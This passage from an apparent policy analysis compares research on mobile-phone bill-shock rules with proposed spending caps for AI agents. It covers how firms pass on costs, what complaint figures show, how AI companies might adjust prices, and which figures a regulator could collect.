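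The two studies make different assumptions about what consumers know. Chen and colleagues assume that people misremember how much they have called, but are aware of this and correctly expect the consequences. Grubb and Osborne allow people to mispredict their future use. They could estimate these mistakes because they saw the same students' bills month after month, whereas Chen and colleagues had one bill per household. Chen and colleagues also assume that a single alert reveals a customer's whole error for the month, which they acknowledge may overstate the benefit of alerts.

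Jiang's 2014 version of the model, which used bills from 2000 and 2001, also predicted an average gain, but with very different prices. Monthly fees rose by 39% to 45% and overage prices fell by 57% to 63%. The heaviest quarter of users gained $11 a month, but most of the people affected were worse off, since the middle two quarters each lost about $1. The lightest quarter hardly changed because few of them had a phone at all.

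Both studies expect carriers to change their prices, but not all regulated firms do so. In a post for the LSE business blog, Grubb cites research on a 2009 American law that limited credit card late and over-limit fees. Banks did not raise other prices to make up for the lost fees, and cardholders saved $12 billion a year. Grubb argues that a regulator can partly predict the outcome by measuring how strongly consumers respond to prices and how much of a cost increase firms pass on to consumers.

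Alerts are also more promising where the basic service is free. In Grubb's analysis, competition has already pushed the monthly fee on many American checking accounts to zero, so banks keep overdraft income they would otherwise return through lower fees. An alert can then reduce the bank's profit instead of raising the customer's fee. The same could be true of an AI service that has a free plan but charges a lot for extra use, although the company might respond by ending the free plan.

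### What complaint figures can show

Regulators often judge phone rules by complaints and surveys, which are easy to collect. But much of the fall in reported bill shock in Canada probably came from bigger data allowances rather than the caps. Customers with unlimited plans don't pay overage charges, whether or not the law requires a cap.

Complaints can rise because a rule works. An alert draws attention to a charge the customer might have missed, and a new right to a refund gives people a reason to complain. Complaints also leave out most customers whose monthly fee went up by $2 to replace lost overage income, since few would recognise the connection.

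The way a rule starts can provide better evidence. Canada gave SaskTel six months longer than other carriers to introduce caps, so a researcher with the bills could compare SaskTel's customers with other carriers' customers during those months. British customers got the right to a bill limit only when they signed a new contract from October 1, 2018. Comparing people who renewed in September with people who renewed in October would show what the offer achieved, as long as companies had not pushed some customers to renew early. Australia's exemption for unlimited plans is less useful because people often choose those plans to avoid extra charges.

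A randomised trial, like those at the British banks, is the best way to measure how people react to an alert, but it cannot show how firms will change their prices. If 36,000 people in a trial pay slightly less, their bank has little reason to change what all its customers pay. A regulator could run trials first and then track prices after the rule applies to the whole market. It could also choose at random which firms start six months early, though competing firms may copy each other's prices during that time.

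### How AI companies might respond

Making AI companies pay for overshoot would give them little reason to raise prices. In the earlier example of $900 loops, refunds would cost 90 cents per user per year, which is less than 0.4% of the $240 a user pays each year for a $20 monthly subscription.

Losing income from ordinary extra use could matter more. The University of Toronto Mississauga reports that about 20% of students on the $35 to $55 plans paid roughly $20 a month in overage. If subscribers to a $20 AI plan did the same, extra use would bring in an average of $4 a month per subscriber. A rule that ended this income could push the fee towards $24, though the rise would be smaller if the company no longer had to supply the extra use. At $24, four fifths of subscribers would pay $48 more a year, and the fifth who had been paying for extra use would pay $192 less.

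A company could also keep the fee the same and include less usage. If a $20 plan went from 10 million tokens to 8 million, the price per million would rise from $2 to $2.50, or 25%. Subscribers might not notice, especially if the company described the allowance only in general terms. Sending more of the work to a cheaper model would have a similar effect.

Companies are also likely to respond to a law on agent spending by selling prepaid credits. Google and OpenAI already do this, but not because of such a law, so their example shows what companies find practical, not how they would react to a law. Prepayment prevents most surprise bills, but a customer who buys $20 of credits and uses only $15 before they expire has paid a third more for that use. A rule could require companies to refund unused credits.

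Caps on agents could still help consumers more than phone alerts did, because much of the spending that caps prevent buys very little of value. A student who went over a phone allowance was still talking to someone, but an agent stuck in a loop produces nothing useful, so stopping it resembles the $2 row in the first table. Stopping an agent in the middle of useful work is closer to the $12 row, so how much a cap helps consumers depends partly on whether the agent can pause, ask and resume.

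### The figures a regulator should collect

| Figure | How to measure it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Overshoot | Spending above the cap, in dollars and as a share of the cap, for the typical account and the worst 1% | It falls if the company persuades people to remove their caps |
| Refunds | Share of claims paid, amount paid and days taken | Claims fall if the form is hard to find |
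| Halted tasks | Share of tasks that stop at a cap, share that users resume, and money spent on those they abandon | A low number may mean that most caps are too high to matter |
| Caps raised or removed | Share of accounts, and how much the limit rose | A rise may reflect heavier use, not pressure from the company |
| Price paid | All fees, extra charges and expired credits, divided by use, for light and heavy users separately | A better model may need fewer tokens for the same job |

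The regulator needs these figures from at least a year before the rule starts, since companies may raise prices in anticipation. It also has to read them together, because if overshoot falls while the lightest quarter of users pay 20% more, the rule has moved the cost to people who rarely caused the problem.

Halted tasks are the hardest to interpret because some are successes. Suppose 1,000 tasks reach a $15 cap. In 700, the user approves more money and the agent finishes. In 200, the agent was stuck in a loop that would have wasted another $40 per task, so the cap saves $8,000. In the last 100, the users wanted the result but did not see the request in time, and they lose the $1,500 already spent. The cap is worth having, but the company should improve how it notifies users. It could ask a sample of users whether they had wanted the task to continue, to tell the last two groups apart.

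Tokens are a poor measure of what a customer gets, so the regulator could use a fixed set of tasks, such as planning a weekend trip and sorting 500 photographs. Every six months, it could buy each service as an ordinary customer, run the tasks, and record the full price and whether the agent succeeded. It would have to run each task several times because costs vary so much between runs. It could use the same accounts to test whether spending caps are enforced, by giving an agent an endless job with a $50 cap and checking the final bill. If the caps held, 100 of these tests would cost at most $5,000 in agent spending. With its own results, the regulator would not have to rely only on companies' reports.
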